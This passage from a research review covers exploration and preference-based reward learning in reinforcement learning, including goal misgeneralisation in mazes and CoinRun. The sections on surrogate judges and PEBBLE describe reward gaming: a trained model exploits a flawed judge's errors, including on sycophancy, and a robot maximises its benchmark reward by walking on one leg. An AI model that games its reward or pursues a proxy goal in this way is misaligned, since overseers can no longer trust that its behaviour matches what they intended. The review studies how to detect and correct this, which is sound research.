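Rewarding state entropy can also make rare bad outcomes worse, because the agent gains entropy from varied paths even if some are risky. For any entropy weight α and any amount M, there is an environment where adding the entropy term lowers the average return in the worst runs by M.

The group trained agents to cross an empty grid from the top left to the bottom right, then changed the grid:

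- When a large wall blocked part of the grid, agents with state entropy succeeded much more often than those with action entropy or neither.
- With small obstacles scattered around, both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy had a slight advantage.
- When the goal moved to a random position, state entropy helped most.

State entropy also helped a simulated arm push a puck around an unexpected wall. All the agents with state entropy used some action entropy too, to keep training stable.

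These benefits depend on a good estimate of state entropy. In D dimensions, the error of the nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks as n^(−1/D) with the number of runs n, while the error of the estimated return shrinks as n^(−1/2). With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many runs for entropy but four times as many for the return. If the agent estimates entropy from a single run, it may learn to take the longest route to the goal every time. In the puck experiment, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over action entropy when each estimate used four runs, although performance without the wall hardly changed.

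The test with the moved goal resembles the mouse experiment, because the goal was always in the same corner during training. But the test measured only how often the agent reached the moved goal, and an agent that wanders widely on its way to the old corner will sometimes reach it by chance. The theorem has the same limitation, since it compares returns for a fixed policy. State entropy can therefore protect the agent's reward without making the agent seek the moved goal.

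### Measuring which goal the agent pursues

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how widely agents explore and then counted how often they pursue a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured whether agents pursued a proxy goal, but they varied the method for choosing training levels, not how the agent explored within them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure that would suit such an experiment. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then put two objects in each test maze. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They then fitted a single preference score for each object. These scores correctly predicted which object agents would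 reach first more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents were not just behaving erratically. However, Brown and Young varied the order of the training tasks, not the amount of exploration.

Another test is to change only the suspected clue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to answer factual questions with a web search and maths questions by running code. In training, the factual questions came with the same piece of text. When the researchers added this text to maths questions, the agent searched the web, which shows that the text influenced its choice of tool.

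Researchers could test the effect of exploration directly by training two groups of mice in mazes where the cheese is sometimes away from the corner but hard to reach, as in the second maze below the trapdoor. One group would explore more widely, and everything else would be the same. The researchers would then put the cheese away from the corner in new mazes and record where each mouse went first. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

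| Training | Cheese first | Corner first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little exploration | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Wide exploration, result A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Wide exploration, result B | 40% | 30% | 30% |

In both results, twice as many mice find the cheese first. In result A, fewer mice get lost, but just as many go to the corner. Only result B would be evidence that wider exploration had turned mice away from the proxy goal.

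## Does state entropy help when the reward has to be learned?

In most of the experiments so far, a program could compute the correct reward for any state the agent reached. For many tasks nobody can write such a program, but people can still recognise good behaviour. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. The agent learns a reward from these choices. The learned reward can be badly wrong about behaviour that none of the clips showed, so exploration also determines which behaviour the teacher can judge.

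### PEBBLE: explore first, then ask

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, put entropy-based pretraining in front of this process. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with no task reward. It earns the nearest-neighbour reward, with neighbours from the replay buffer.
2. The method draws many pairs of clips from the buffer and shows the teacher those for which the current learned reward predicts the answer least confidently. Clips last 50 steps for walking robots and 10 for robot arms.
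3. Three networks learn a reward from the answers. They assume that the teacher prefers clip 1 with probability e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total rewards. If the totals differ by 2, the teacher picks the better clip 88% of the time.
4. The method recomputes the reward of every stored transition, because the old values came from an outdated reward.
5. The agent trains on the relabelled data with soft actor-critic and collects new data. The walking robots return to step 2 every 20,000 steps.

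This reward evens out the buffer rather than the current policy's visits, which suits PEBBLE because the clips also come from the buffer.

In most tests, a program acted as the teacher and based its answers on the true reward. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. An earlier preference method, given at least as many answers, did not match the version of it trained on the true reward.

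The comparison with and without pretraining used a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 answers and ten runs. Relabelling the old data improved performance significantly. Adding pretraining sped up learning further and raised the final performance. Lee, Smith and Abbeel attribute this to more varied clips, which lead to a better reward. But pretraining also gives the agent a better starting policy and more data, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The pretraining also lasted only about ten episodes, compared with 2 million steps in URLB. The result shows that some early variety helps, but it does not show that the agent has to cover its states evenly.

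In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah with two teachers, one who preferred speed and one who preferred low effort. With state-entropy pretraining, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended with higher returns than it did without it. The published algorithm takes all its clips from the pretraining data, so variety in that data should matter more than in PEBBLE, which keeps adding new clips.

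Pretraining can also be risky outside a simulator. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) warns that the agent may behave undesirably while it explores, since no teacher has given it feedback. The paper keeps pretraining because its experiments are simulated and the agent would otherwise start with almost no stored data to learn from.

People can correct a reward that a designer got wrong. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 answers from one of the researchers, it learned to use both legs.

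### What one clip can settle

Suppose a robot moves between a hall, a kitchen and a cellar, and the clips shown so far contain only the hall and the kitchen. Two rewards fit the teacher's answers:

| Room | Appears in the clips | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Cellar | No | −2 | 2 |

Each clip has the same total under both rewards, so they predict the same answer to every question. Ten thousand more comparisons of hall and kitchen would not show which one the teacher wants. If the teacher wants A and the robot learns B, it will go to the cellar and stay there, getting −2 per step under A instead of the 1 it could get in the kitchen.

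The teacher now compares a new clip, with two steps in the hall and one in the cellar, to a clip with three steps in the hall. The teacher would prefer the cellar clip 12% of the time under A and 88% of the time under B. If the two rewards seemed equally likely before and the teacher prefers the hall, A is now 88% likely. If all three steps of the new clip were in the cellar, the same answer would make A 99.8% likely. The exact value of the cellar is still unknown, but it is enough to know that the kitchen is better.

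Real teachers make mistakes, which makes each answer less reliable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated imperfect teachers, and PEBBLE often performed poorly on it when the teacher could give wrong answers.

A clip of the cellar also has to exist and be selected for comparison. If one stored clip in 10,000 shows the cellar, 1,400 random pairs have only a 24% chance of including it. Exploration that visits all three rooms equally makes such clips common. Selecting pairs on which A and B disagree finds the clip immediately, but only if the robot has been to the cellar.

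### When a small error leads to a large loss

A learned reward can be accurate on average over the labelled data and still lead to a very bad policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this for language models. An automatic judge scores the model's outputs, experts label a few of them, and the researchers correct the judge before training the model on its scores. If h is the true reward and r the corrected one, the loss compared with training on h is at most

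(β/2) × C × Var(h − r).

The variance is over the outputs that the experts label. It replaces the average squared error because adding the same constant to every reward does not affect training. β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the model's original behaviour. C is a coverage factor, similar to the worst-case ratio of Jin and colleagues. It is the largest ratio of how often a trained model might produce an output to how often that output appears for labelling, across the models trained for r, for h and for every weighted average of the two.

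The paper's simplified example shows how large C can be. Suppose a language model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times. The judge correctly gives good answers a reward of 0, but it gives bad answers 1 when they deserve −1. On the model's ordinary outputs, the judge's average squared error is only 0.004. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × judge's reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 10, bad answers become about 22,000 times as likely relative to good ones, and the trained model gives them 96% of the time.

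Labelling additional ordinary outputs is a slow remedy. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers, all equally likely, and each label corrects the judge only for that answer. The paper's theorem implies that even after 71,000 labels, there is a 95% chance that the trained model still gives bad answers at least 73% of the time.

Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label outputs from a model already trained on the flawed judge, giving extra weight to that model's rarer outputs. About 1,540 labels are enough to correct every bad answer with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, while labelling ordinary outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, an assumption that usually cannot be checked.

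In this small example, it would also work for the experts to label answers drawn uniformly from all 101, and about 770 labels would be enough. For real language models, nearly all labels chosen this way would be wasted, because almost every possible text is gibberish that no trained model would produce. The labels need to cover what a policy might do after it has been trained on a reward, which can be a tiny part of everything it could do.

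*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar bound, with a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the data used to learn the reward. The bound assumes that everything the policy does had a nonzero probability in those data, so it does not cover a cellar that could not have appeared in them.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to the labelled examples that the current policy is likely to produce, and refits the reward as the policy changes. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. Reweighting cannot help with situations absent from the labelled examples.

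### Choosing the clips before anyone answers

PEBBLE comes with no proof that its exploration is sufficient. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide one for a method that chooses all its comparisons before the teacher answers any. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The method has four steps:

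1. Explore without a reward until a learned model predicts the transitions well. In small environments, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues can do this.
2. Use the model to find two policies whose average features differ as much as possible in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. Add the pair to the list and repeat.
3. Run each pair of policies once and ask the teacher which run is better.
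4. Fit the weights to the answers, then compute the best policy for the resulting reward.

In the house, the features are the number of steps spent in each room. The second step scores a pair of policies by vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between their features. Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and gains a term vvᵀ for every pair chosen. If Σ starts as the identity, comparing three steps in the hall with three in the kitchen scores 18. After that pair is chosen, repeating it would score only 0.95, while comparing the hall with the cellar would score 13.7. The method therefore chooses a pair that includes the cellar next, and it doesn't need rewards A and B to do so.

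The method needs about κ²d²/ε² answers from the teacher to get within ε of the best policy, ignoring constants and the length of the episode. Having more states requires more exploration but not more answers, so it takes only more of the robot's time. The teacher can answer all the questions in one sitting, and the same data also work for any other reward built from the same features.

The saving depends on having few features. If nothing is known about the reward, each state-action pair needs its own feature, so d = SA and the number of answers grows with the square of the number of states.

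The factor κ can also be very large. It is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the teacher prefers one run to the other. When the teacher almost always prefers one run, the answers give little information about how much better it is. If total rewards can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000, and the bound contains κ². Zhan and colleagues reduce this problem by having the teacher compare single actions, which usually differ much less in value than whole runs.

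### Two rewards for CoinRun

In the original CoinRun failure, agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level later ran past coins placed elsewhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, kept two possible rewards instead of committing to one. Their agent first trained on the usual levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each, about 2,500 in total, without rewards. The ACE algorithm used these images and the original training data to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

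A person then looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose between them, which is a single bit of feedback. The agent trained for 100,000 more steps in the changed levels with the chosen reward. A "prudent" version received no human feedback and maximised the average of the two rewards. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
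|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent did barely better than an agent that only moves right. The agent with the chosen reward also turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the final wall. Turning back is better evidence of a changed goal than the score alone.

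The improvement required data from levels where the two goals differ, and they do not differ in the original levels. The comparison also favours ACE, because the standard agent had no extra training in the changed levels. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers cannot examine how it found exactly the two rewards that mattered.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 as the teacher for the mouse. They interrupted training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 descriptions of the mouse's runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed at random, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. A reward learned from its answers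 replaced the original for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes.

The mouse then earned more reward in the test mazes for seven of the ten training settings, which differed in the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The method did not help when the cheese was always in the corner during training. The learned reward could penalise going to an empty corner, but the mouse never encountered one in training. Comparing clips from distinguishing levels can therefore improve the reward without changing the policy, unless the agent also trains in such levels.

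### Even coverage or disagreement?

State entropy takes no account of what the teacher cares about, so a robot can fill its buffer with arm positions that make no difference to the task. The alternative is to go where the learned rewards disagree. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added such a bonus to PEBBLE. Their method, RUNE, pays the agent

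average of the learned rewards + b × their standard deviation,

where the weight b shrinks during training. In the house, rewards A and B average 0 in the cellar with a standard deviation of 2, against an average of 1 and no disagreement in the kitchen. The robot goes to the cellar as long as b is above 0.5.

On robot-arm tasks, RUNE improved on PEBBLE more than a continuing state-entropy bonus or either of two curiosity bonuses did. With 10,000 answers, RUNE raised the success rate at sweeping an object into a hole from 80% to 100%, though there were only five runs and results varied widely between them. All of these agents started with PEBBLE's state-entropy pretraining, so the experiment supports switching to disagreement once there are answers to learn from, but not skipping the pretraining.

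Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, went further and dropped the pretraining. Their agent plans with several learned models of the reward, the transitions and long-run value, and favours plans on which they are uncertain. It also asks about clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Over ten robot-arm tasks, it averaged 76.1% success during training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. Removing one part at a time shows where the gain came from:

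| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without transition uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Seeking out uncertain rewards made almost no difference on its own. Choosing good questions mattered more, and so did seeking out places where the robot could not yet predict the effects of its actions. Each version had only a few runs per task, so gaps of one or two points mean little, but the table doesn't support exploring only where the agent's reward estimates disagree.

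The evidence on whether it helps to choose questions carefully is mixed. In the PEBBLE experiments, asking about uncertain pairs beat asking about random pairs on the four-legged robot and on most of the harder arm tasks, but not on simpler ones. Adikari and colleagues found only a modest gain from active selection. PEBBLE's rule also has a flaw, because a 50:50 prediction can mean that the two clips are equally good. The rule would accept two clips of the kitchen, for example, although the answer would teach the robot nothing. Choosing pairs on which several learned rewards disagree avoids this problem.

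Disagreement has a more serious weakness when the aim is to catch a proxy goal, because it reveals a gap only where at least one of the learned rewards differs from the others. Three networks trained on clips with the cheese always in the corner may all give the corner a high reward. They would then agree about an empty corner, and the teacher would not be asked about it. State entropy does not depend on the learned rewards, so it can still bring the agent to an empty corner if one is reachable. The teacher must also see the clip, and choosing questions by disagreement would not ensure that. Setting aside a tenth of 1,400 questions for randomly chosen pairs of clips would give a 94% chance of showing the teacher any given situation that appears in 1% of the clips, even if all the learned rewards are wrong about it in the same way.
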